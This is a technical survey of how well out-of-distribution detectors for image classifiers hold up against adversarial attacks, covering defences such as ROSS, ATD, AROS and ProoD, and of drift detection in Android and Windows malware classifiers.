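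An attacker's control over pixels depends on how images reach the system. Someone who uploads a file can set every value exactly, but someone who wants to fool a camera has to change the scene, and distance, lighting and camera noise may wipe out a change of 8/255. A physical attacker can make visible changes, though, since people tend to ignore a sticker on a sign. Lorenz and colleagues tested something closer to this by altering a 60-by-60-pixel square in each ImageNet photograph, with no limit on how much the pixel values could change. Although the squares were visible, the energy score's AUROC was 11%, while the Mahalanobis score's was 90%. They made these changes digitally and aimed them at the classifier, so the results don't show how well a printed sticker designed to fool the detector would work.

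## A 2026 attempt to harden detectors, and its limits

In 2026, Stoica and colleagues proposed ROSS, a defence that doesn't require retraining the classifier, which suits engineers who already have one in use. It scores many noisy copies of an input instead of the input itself. It can be added to most post-hoc detectors and makes them much harder to fool. But when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the limit used in the 2022 re-test, the hardened detectors are still close to guessing.

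### How ROSS computes a score

ROSS makes 25 copies of the input and adds random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about three times the size of an 8/255 change. An existing detector, such as the softmax score, then scores every copy. ROSS takes the median of these scores, S_med, and their median absolute deviation, σ_med, which measures how much they vary.

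Suppose there are only five copies, with scores of 0.76, 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.91. The median is 0.80. The distances from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.11, with a median of 0.02. If the highest score rose from 0.91 to 5, neither median would change, but the average score would roughly double.

Stoica and colleagues expected in-distribution (ID) inputs to have stable scores and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to have erratic ones. Some OOD inputs, however, have scores that are low and very stable, so a simple reward for stability would help them pass. ROSS therefore rewards stability only when the median exceeds a cut-off, S₉₅, which engineers set so that 95% of held-out ID inputs exceed it. The final score is

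S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med),

where λ sets the size of the reward. The table applies the formula to three invented inputs, with a cut-off of 0.6 and λ = 0.05, the value in the paper's main experiments.

| Median | Deviation | Calculation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.6 + 0.2 × 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | any | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 |

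The reward cannot move an input across the cut-off, so an operator who sets the alarm threshold at 0.6 gets the same alarms as from the median alone. The deviation matters only at a higher threshold, such as 1.0, where the detector accepts the first input and flags the second.

This makes it puzzling that adding the reward to the median reportedly cut the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 46% for GEN, a score based on how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. Such a drop should hardly be possible if the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The figures probably follow the opposite convention, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measures the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged.

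Most of the benefit seems to come from the median. Without an attack, the reward raised GEN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 84.7%, but changed it by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It lowered the energy score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 87.5% to 84.4%. The deviation by itself had an AUROC of 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet, so OOD inputs were usually more stable than in-distribution ones on those datasets, contrary to the method's premise. Stoica and colleagues did not test the median alone under attack, so it is unclear how much the deviation helps in that setting.

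### Results under attack

The table shows AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets. The attacker alters either OOD images to disguise them or ID images to cause false alarms. The detector fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes. PRO is an earlier method that searches near each input for the lowest score it can find.

| Detector | OOD altered, 2/255 | OOD altered, 4/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 | ID altered, 8/255 |
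|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Softmax with ROSS | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 | 35.5 |
| fDBD with PRO | 74.9 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 54.1 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 59.1 |

PRO helps against false alarms but does little against disguised OOD images. ROSS works about equally well against both, because random noise doesn't favour either one. With ROSS, the detector is still usable at a perturbation size of 2/255. At 8/255, an AUROC of 3.8% means that a disguised image almost always looks more familiar than a genuine one. ROSS removes that advantage but restores little ability to tell the two apart. On CIFAR-100, all the hardened detectors scored between 37% and 45% at 8/255, which is worse than guessing. The team did not report attacks on ImageNet.

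More noise gives more protection but also obscures the image for the detector. With a noise level of 0.025, ROSS on the GEN score had an AUROC of 91% without an attack and 19% when the OOD images were altered by 8/255. These figures were 85% and 54% at a noise level of 0.1, and 59% and 50% at 0.25. The six-point loss without an attack at 0.1 is large for a service that rarely faces attacks, though Stoica and colleagues call it minimal.

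Speed is less of a problem. On a consumer graphics card, scoring a CIFAR-10 image took 11.4 milliseconds with ROSS and 9.6 without. The difference is small because the card can process all 25 copies at once. A server that is already busy would not have that spare capacity, so processing 25 times as many images would slow it down more.

### Whether the attack was strong enough

These results come from attacks that ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the base score. The attacker computed a change to the image that would fool softmax or fDBD, and ROSS then scored the altered image. On its own, this test shows only that attacks on the base score transfer poorly to ROSS. The original tests of OSAD had a similar weakness, because they never targeted its detection score.

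Stoica and colleagues also attacked the full method and briefly describe the result in an appendix. They used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws of noise to find a change that works on most of them. On CIFAR-10, this attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They cite earlier work suggesting that averaging helps only when the noise is at least five times stronger than theirs. Attacks without gradient access could not reliably degrade the score with changes of up to 8/255 either.

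This evidence is useful but limited. The test used five noisy copies instead of 25 and a budget of 4/255, and the appendix gives no table of results. The adaptive attack was also weaker than the simpler attack on the base score. An attacker who knows the whole method can always use the simpler attack, so the best possible attack on ROSS is at least as strong. The adaptive attack must therefore have missed better changes to the input. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a randomised defence fell short in a similar way.

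Because the reward divides by the deviation, it has no upper limit. In the invented example, an input with a median of only 0.65 and a deviation of 0.001 would score 0.6 + 0.05 × 51 = 3.15, far above the 1.3 of the most convincing input in the table. An attacker could therefore look for changes that make the scores steady, for example by pushing the softmax score so close to 1 that noise barely affects it. An attack on the base score might steady the scores by accident, but it doesn't search for changes that do so.

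### Defences that change the training

Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a light first line of defence, and accept that stronger attacks may call for adversarially trained detectors. ALOE, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains on altered images of both kinds. Its training loss is

L = L_class(altered ID image) + 0.5 · L_flat(altered outlier).

The first term penalises the network for mislabelling altered ID images, and the second penalises it for favouring any class on altered outliers. At each training step, PGD first searches for the changes that maximise these penalties. The outliers come from a collection of 80 million small web images, excluding any that appear in the ID dataset.

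With changes of 1/255 to both ID and OOD images, ALOE had an AUROC of 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.1% for ordinary outlier exposure. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10, but from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. Training takes longer because of the attacks. Chen and colleagues used two PGD steps per image at 1/255, and their rule would require nine at 8/255.

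ATOM, from several of the same researchers, searches a large pool of outliers for those hardest for the current network to detect and trains on altered versions of them, but it does not defend against altered ID images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 44.7% when they altered the OOD images and 15.6% when they altered the ID images, compared with 98.3% without an attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, also found ATOM much less robust than its designers had claimed. They retrained it and altered only the OOD images, by 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.6/255. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was between 20% and 24% for three collections of real images. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was much higher, at 50% to 76%, but it classified only 68% of ordinary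 images correctly, compared with 77% for a normally trained network. Results varied between training runs, and some runs produced almost no robustness.

#### Generated outliers

With ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of OOD inputs than a fixed collection of outliers can. ATD trains two networks against each other. A generator produces fake outliers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from ID inputs. The generator produces features instead of images, because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. A separate classifier, trained beforehand to resist attacks, extracts the features of real images.

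ATD also trains on altered ID images and on altered photographs of food, which serve as real outliers. It leaves the generated outliers unaltered, since the generator is already trained to make them fool the discriminator. In a variant that generated whole images, altering those images too made the detector worse.

On CIFAR-10, ATD had an AUROC of 94.3% without an attack. Under attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255, it had 83.7% when the team altered the ID images, 86.2% when they altered the OOD images and 69.3% when they altered both. Much of this robustness depends on the attack-resistant feature extractor. With an ordinary one, the AUROC when both were altered fell to 2.9%. To use ATD, engineers need that extractor, a set of real outliers for training and another OOD dataset for choosing the best discriminator.

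#### Features that return after a push

Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, proposed a defence called AROS that needs no real outliers. It starts by training a classifier on attacked ID images and fitting a normal distribution to the features of each class. Points from the low-density edges of these distributions serve as fake OOD inputs. A further layer then treats each list of features as the starting state z(0) of a system that changes over time:

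dz/dt = h(z).

A state where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, meaning the system stays there unless disturbed. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the system returns to it after any small enough disturbance. For example, if z is a single number and dz/dt = −(z − 3), the equilibrium is 3. A disturbance of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5e⁻⁵, or about 0.003, over five units of time, the running time AROS uses. If z is a list of numbers, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable when all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of h at that point have negative real parts. This is guaranteed if every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. AROS adds penalties to the training loss that push the matrix towards this form. A final layer keeps the equilibria of ID and fake OOD inputs well apart, so that a disturbed input is less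 likely to settle at the wrong one.

Mirzaei and Mathis altered both ID and OOD images by up to 8/255 and ran PGD for 1,000 steps. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC of AROS fell from 88.2% without an attack to 80.1%. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, reduced it to 78.9%, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack reduced it to 76.4%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it stayed between 68% and 75% on five OOD datasets. Most of the computation is in training, which in the experiments used a very large network and 200 passes through the data, with a ten-step attack on each batch.

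The stability theorem does not guarantee these results. Under the theorem, small enough disturbances of the features die away, but it doesn't specify how small, and a change of 8/255 to the pixels may move the features a long way. The penalties also encourage stability without ensuring it at every point. Testing is difficult too, because a layer that shrinks disturbances also shrinks the gradients that PGD uses. AutoAttack partly addresses this, since one of its components doesn't use gradients. Even so, AROS kept an AUROC of 56.7% under attack when the team built it on an ordinarily trained classifier, which attacks usually defeat completely. Either the added layer is remarkably effective or the attack was too weak, and finding out which would require outside attempts to break AROS.

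#### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Ranking these defences by attacked AUROC would be misleading, as the results for ALOE and ATD on CIFAR-10 show. For every row, the testers altered both ID and OOD images.

| Defence | Tested by | Budget | OOD data | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | Chen and colleagues | 1/255 | six datasets | 91.3 |
| ALOE | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | eight datasets | 28.7 |
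| ALOE | Mirzaei and Mathis | 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 16.1 |
| ATD | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | eight datasets | 69.3 |
| ATD | Mirzaei and Mathis | 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 37.1 |

ATD scored 32 points lower in one test than in another with the same attack budget. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the higher score to easier data, because the eight datasets include handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. The ROSS experiments altered only one group of images at a time, an attack that is easier to withstand than the one used to test AROS.

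Averaging over attacks creates another problem. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li and colleagues report that their method, which also avoids large outlier datasets, beat ATD's AUROC by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10, averaged over five kinds of attack and one test with no attack. An attacker would pick whichever attack works best, so the lowest result is a better measure of security than the average.

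### Detectors with a proof

A detector's measured performance under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness. A certified detector also has a calculated lower limit that holds against every attack within a given budget. Its true worst-case performance lies between the two limits.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculated such limits for OOD images with interval bound propagation. Each pixel enters the network as a range, from x − ε to x + ε, instead of a single value. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.4, ε is 0.1, and a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1). The unit's output is largest when x₁ is at its highest, 0.6, and x₂ at its lowest, 0.3, which gives 0.4. At the opposite extremes the sum is −0.6, so the unit outputs 0. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, the output stays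 between 0 and 0.4. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and so on until the last layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence in any class.

The limits are valid but can be much too loose. If two units both output x₁, their difference is always zero, but the method doesn't account for their dependence on the same pixel and gives the difference a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the approach suits fairly shallow networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network, GOOD, to make the upper limits on its confidence small on a large set of outliers. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 version of GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% after any change of up to 0.01. The minimum with ten classes is 10%.

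GOOD's classification accuracy suffers on harder tasks because the whole network has to be simple enough to certify. Meinke and colleagues avoided this in ProoD by certifying only a small separate network that estimates p(i|x), the probability that an input is ID. An ordinary classifier of any size supplies the class probabilities p(y|x, i), and with K classes the two are combined as

p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x)).

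Suppose there are ten classes and the certified network guarantees that p(i|x) stays below 0.2 for every permitted change to an OOD image. Even if the attacker makes the large classifier 100% confident, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. On unaltered OOD images, the large classifier usually already has low confidence because it was trained with outlier exposure, so the combination detects them about as well as outlier exposure alone.

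ProoD also fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved ordinary ReLU networks have far from the training data. The small network's last layer has only negative weights, and the inputs to that layer are never negative. Along almost any line away from the origin, those inputs eventually grow in proportion to the distance, so p(i|x) falls to zero and the combined confidence falls to 1/K.

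The table gives examples of the guaranteed AUROC, the lowest that any permitted change to the OOD images could produce. All figures except the budget are percentages. GOOD-80 applies the worst-case training to the easiest 80% of the outliers in each batch, and GOOD-100 applies it to all of them.

| Method and ID data | OOD data | Budget | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC | Classifier accuracy |
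|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| GOOD-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.0 | 54.2 | 90.1 |
| GOOD-80, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 90.1 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.01 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 95.0 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.01 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 77.2 |
| ProoD, photographs of animals | cars | 0.01 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 97.3 |

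The result in the first row is impressive, since 0.03 is nearly 8/255, but house numbers are easy to tell from photographs. On CIFAR-10, training GOOD on the worst case for every outlier raised the guarantee to 54.2% but cut ordinary detection to 70%. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD on the same outliers as ProoD, its guarantees were similar or slightly better, but its accuracy was only 87%. ProoD's guarantees are weak in absolute terms. An overly cautious calculation doesn't explain this, because actual attacks lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 points of the guarantee on every OOD dataset.

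The proofs from these methods are narrow. They cover altered OOD images, but not altered ID images that cause false alarms. They also assume that each pixel value changes by no more than a set limit, which excludes stickers and rotations. The calculation starts from the unaltered OOD image, which an operator never sees during an attack, and it can't help if that image already gets a high score. The guaranteed AUROC therefore applies only to a particular collection of test images. Meinke and colleagues add that no method at the time, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on the FPR95 under attack, so the proofs provide little assurance about a detector running at the usual threshold.

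*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also used noise, introducing a way to certify the confidence of any classifier on OOD data, including deep ones. The guarantee holds for changes up to a set total straight-line (ℓ2) length, rather than up to a set amount per pixel value. Small changes to each value can add up, since moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

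A similar theorem applies to medians of noisy scores, like those in ROSS. If a change to the input has a total length equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the new median can't exceed the 84th percentile of the original noisy scores. At two standard deviations, the limit is the 98th percentile. With ROSS's noise of 0.1, a full 8/255 attack has a length of more than 17 standard deviations, so the theorem gives no practical limit. Any evidence that ROSS protects against attacks of that size therefore comes only from experiments.

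### What a provider could claim under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs, and the article expressly mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market, and not primarily on the business that uses it.

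The rules for high-risk systems are not binding yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum AUROC and requires no mathematical proof. A provider using ROSS could truthfully state that a 40-step attack on the underlying score, at 8/255, left an AUROC of 53%. A provider using ProoD could state that no change of up to 0.01 to a certain set of house-number images can lower the AUROC below 53.3%. The second claim is stronger because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Neither claim would justify telling a customer that the system detects adversarial inputs.

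To support a claim about a real product, the provider would need to test an attack on the complete system, using images from the product's own setting and the threshold the product uses. The results should include the rate of false alarms an attacker can cause, since the article covers any attempt to alter a system's performance, not only disguised inputs. Describing what happens after an alarm would also help, because the article allows robustness to be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans.

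Hardening a detector can also make the article's requirements conflict. Raising the noise in ROSS from 0.025 to 0.1 improves detection under attack but makes the detector miss more of the unfamiliar inputs that arise by accident. A hospital scanner on a closed network might reasonably use the lower setting, while a public website that accepts uploads might need the higher one. The provider has to choose a setting and be able to defend it, which requires some estimate of how often attacks will occur.

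## Malware detection, where attackers create the new data

In malware detection, every malicious program that reaches the filter comes from someone who wants it to get through, whereas an engineer who protects an image classifier may have to guess how often attacks will occur. The malware's author can rewrite any part of the program as long as it still works, unlike an image attacker limited to pixel changes of 8/255. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) attributes the constant change in malware to profit, which leads malware authors to disguise their programs, develop new exploits and find new ways of making money. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026).

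### Signatures and anomalies

Malware scanners traditionally rely on signature matching. An analyst studies a malicious program, picks out something distinctive, such as a sequence of instructions, and adds it to a list that the scanner compares with each new file. A match is strong evidence that the file is malicious, and it identifies the program. But somebody has to catch and study a program before it has a signature, so this method finds only known threats. Kamol and colleagues add that signatures take a lot of manual work and often fail when malware authors disguise their code or change it quickly.

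Anomaly detection is meant to find unknown threats. A detector learns what ordinary programs or network traffic look like and flags whatever differs. This is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, with harmless activity as the in-distribution data.

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why hardly anyone used the many anomaly detectors that researchers had published for computer networks. One reason was that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at spotting something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only examples of normal traffic and must assume that they cover everything normal. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that unusual events happen all the time, and most are harmless.

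Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but each false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. An operator who learns that some activity is unusual must still work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. Finally, good test data were scarce. Many researchers still relied on public datasets from the late 1990s, and a detector could do well on those but be useless on a real network.

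Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks. Most of the malware classifiers discussed below work this way, learning from examples of both malicious and harmless programs.

### How mixed dates inflated test scores

A classifier trained on known malware gets worse as programs change, a problem security researchers call concept drift. Strictly, the term means that p(y|x) changes, for example when features that used to indicate a harmless program now indicate a malicious one. Barbero and colleagues note that the field uses the term for any shift, because the different kinds are hard to separate in practice. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) lists obfuscation, packing (compressing or encrypting code to hide it) and changes to the code's structure as common forms of drift.

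For years, published results gave little sign of a problem. Some Android malware classifiers had F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues suspected that the tests were unrealistic. For *TESSERACT* (2018), they collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known classifiers in several ways. DREBIN uses the permissions an app requests and other contents of its files, while MaMaDroid models which functions call which. The table gives both classifiers' F1 scores.

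| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test apps from all dates, mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last test resembles real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and when researchers mix the dates, almost every family in the test set also has members in the training set. A deployed classifier won't have trained on a family that first appears next year. Android also adds new functions over time, so if the malicious and harmless apps come from different periods, the classifier can take a shortcut and learn to tell the periods apart instead of detecting malware.

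In the realistic test, where the classifiers were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, DREBIN caught on average only 48% of the malware. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three classifiers in the study but came last in this test, behind DREBIN and a deep-learning classifier that scored 0.64.

### Rejecting doubtful answers

If a classifier's answers get worse as it ages, engineers can still try to identify which ones to distrust. Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent to do this, improving on Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017. Barbero's team tested Transcendent mainly with DREBIN, a classifier that separates malicious from harmless apps with a flat boundary. Transcendent handles each new app in three steps.

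1. It gives the app a nonconformity score, which is higher for a less typical member of the predicted class. For DREBIN, this is the distance from the boundary with a minus sign, so apps near the boundary score highest.
2. It calculates a p-value, the share of known apps in the predicted class that have an equal or higher nonconformity score.
3. It accepts the answer if the p-value reaches the threshold for that class. Otherwise it puts the app in quarantine for closer study.

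In the paper's worked example, the new app has a p-value of 0.714 and the system accepts the answer. To set the two thresholds, a search tries random pairs of values on apps from the training period, so it needs no examples of future malware. It picks the pair that gives the accepted apps the highest F1 while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

The team trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next 48 months. Without rejection, the average monthly F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48. Among accepted apps, it rose to 0.76 with a simple version that reserves part of the training data for calibration, and to 0.95 with a version in which ten classifiers vote, each with its own calibration data. Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities gave much smaller gains or none. In the simple version, both the probability and the p-value depend on the distance from the classifier's decision boundary,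 so the p-values probably helped by improving the thresholds rather than by adding information.

Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average. In the simple version, the rejected apps had an F1 of zero, which means the classifier had missed all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have been wrong about every rejected app, but F1 doesn't take account of harmless apps labelled correctly. The dataset contained roughly 14 malicious apps a day, so at least a dozen of the daily rejections must have been harmless, and the classifier may have been right about many of them.

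The 26 rejections a day were about 19% of the dataset's roughly 140 apps a day. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play Store and that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. Rejecting the same share of 10,000 apps would add almost 1,900 a day to the quarantine, about 23 times what that company could review. Engineers can instead set the search to reject as few apps as possible while keeping the F1 on the calibration data at 0.8 or more. In the paper's test, this kept rejections below 10%, but the F1 of accepted apps fell as drift increased.

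### Looking for new families

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) used a classifier that sorts malware into families. Their system, CADE, looks for semantic shift, which here means samples from families missing from the training data.

Distances between samples become less informative when each sample has thousands of features, so CADE first learns a better distance. An encoder compresses each sample to a few numbers, from 1,340 features to 7 numbers in one Android test. It is trained on pairs of samples. If d is the distance between two compressed samples, the penalty is d² when they belong to the same family and max(0, m − d)² when they don't. This pulls samples from the same family together and pushes samples from different families apart until they are at least m apart. Another penalty ensures that a decoder can roughly reconstruct the original features.

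CADE then finds the centre of each family, the median distance of its members from that centre, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of those distances, the same measure of spread that ROSS uses. For a new sample at distance d from a centre, the deviation is

A = |d − median| / MAD.

If A exceeds 3.5 for every known family, CADE flags the sample as drifting. Suppose the members of a family lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 from its centre. The median distance is 1.0, and the absolute differences from it have a median of 0.1. CADE multiplies this by a constant to get the MAD, which is 0.15 if the constant is 1.5. A new sample at distance 1.4 has an A of 2.7, so CADE treats it as a possible member. A sample at distance 2.0 has an A of 6.7, so CADE flags it unless it fits another family. A more spread-out family has a larger MAD, so CADE allows larger distances.

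The team held back each of eight Android malware families from training in turn and tested whether CADE could detect it. The average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend. These figures are somewhat high because they are calculated as if an analyst worked down a ranked list of flagged samples and stopped at the best point. Barbero and colleagues also object that the comparison used Transcend without its thresholds.

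Yang and colleagues ran a test closer to real use with the security company Blue Hexagon. They trained CADE on the ten largest families in a collection of Windows malware and tested it on samples from the following month, which included 160 new families. CADE detected 153 of them, with an F1 of 0.95. When they trained it on 15 families, it detected 140 of 155 new ones and the F1 fell to 0.87. The false alarms came mainly from new variants of known families, some of which had drifted further than samples of the new families. These count as errors in the test, but an analyst would probably want to see them.

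CADE also lists the features that set a flagged sample apart from its nearest family, which helps with Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap. For a sample from the held-back family FakeDoc, it listed 42 features, many of them about sending and reading text messages. FakeDoc makes money by signing its victims up to paid services by text message, so the list would have given an analyst a good start.

In another experiment, the team trained an ordinary malware classifier on one collection of Android apps and tested it on a slightly newer one, where its F1 was only 0.70. Retraining the classifier with 150 labelled samples chosen by CADE raised the F1 to 0.92, compared with 0.76 for 150 samples chosen by Transcend. However, Barbero and colleagues found that the change between these two collections was much larger than natural drift, which makes drifting samples easier to find. Artificial drift does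 let researchers know exactly when the drift began. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study that used a generator of altered malware for this reason.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Larger collections now allow tests over much longer periods. Kamol and colleagues assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 because it had too few valid entries. They tested a standard classifier, LightGBM, without updates. They also tested two methods of adapting to drift, CADE and a 2023 system by Yizheng Chen, Ding and Wagner that picks apps each month for analysts to label and then retrains. The table shows F1 scores in percent for tests that used features taken from the apps' files.

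| Method | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, trained on 2013 | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| CADE | 92.4 | 52.2 | 20.6 |
| Monthly retraining, 400 labels a month | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |

CADE's performance collapsed here despite its success at Blue Hexagon, but the tasks were different. The Blue Hexagon test covered a single month and measured whether CADE could identify samples from new families, while here the system had to separate malicious from harmless apps over many years. Monthly retraining worked far better, though its F1 still fell by 25 points.

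Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, found that this decline can be hard to notice. They trained a LightGBM classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, taken from a collection of just over a million. The classifier missed 1.7% of the malware from the training period, 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% from 2018 onwards. Over the same periods, the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A security team that judged the classifier by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

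Harmless apps change too, and in Kamol and colleagues' collection they had drifted further from their 2013 state than malicious apps had, especially in the structure of their function calls. The team attributes this to new Android functions and programming practices. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary apps from 2013 would therefore have flagged many harmless ones.

Both benchmarks probably understate the problem of unknown threats. They label an app malicious if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it, and harmless if none do. They discard apps flagged by one to three products, which removes many of the hardest cases. Malware that no antivirus product has yet recognised is labelled harmless, so detecting it counts as a false alarm.

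### When malware is made to look familiar

The drift in these tests came from malware authors trying to evade security products in general, so the tests don't show what happens when an author also targets the drift detector. Pendlebury and colleagues describe such attacks as a deliberately created worst case of concept drift. Yang and colleagues left attacks on CADE to future work.

A malware author may be able to evade both a classifier and Transcendent with one strategy. With DREBIN, an app gets a high p-value if it lies far from the decision boundary on the side of its predicted class. Making a malicious app more like ordinary harmless ones therefore raises the classifier's confidence that it is harmless and makes Transcendent less likely to reject that prediction. Rejection works best when a disguise only partly succeeds and leaves the app near the boundary.

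Unlike someone changing pixels, malware authors have to make sure the altered program still runs and does its harm. Yang and colleagues note that this makes such attacks more difficult. In one experiment, they took FakeDoc samples that CADE had flagged and replaced the most important features, about 3% of the total, with values from a typical sample of the nearest known family. After this, 98% of the samples fell within CADE's limits. But the team changed only the list of features, and a real program altered in the same way might no longer work.

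The constraint doesn't always help the defender, because the same behaviour can be harmful in one program and normal in another. Barbero and colleagues give the example of access to a phone's contacts, which is suspicious in a torch app and normal in a messaging app. If a malicious program has the same recorded features as a harmless one, no detector that uses only those features can tell them apart, however well it measures unfamiliarity. Defenders then need other evidence, such as what the program does when it runs. In tests by Kamol and colleagues, combining file contents, behaviour and program structure raised LightGBM's F1 for 2018–2025 from 35.7% to 47.9%, but most of the loss remained.

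### From unknown threat to known threat

Drift detectors are most useful as part of a loop. The detector flags an unfamiliar program, an analyst studies and labels it, and engineers retrain the classifier with the new label. The classifier can then recognise the program's relatives, and the analyst can write a signature for it, but its author can change the program to make it unfamiliar again.

The loop doesn't need many labels to be worthwhile. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month for two years on the apps it was least sure about. With 709 labels, about one a day, its average F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Ten times as many labels raised it to 0.80, and labelling all 71,988 apps raised it only to 0.82. These figures assume the labels are correct and arrive on time. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over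 time even with retraining. *CITADEL* (2025) adds that malware often changes abruptly, which undermines sample-selection methods that assume gradual change.

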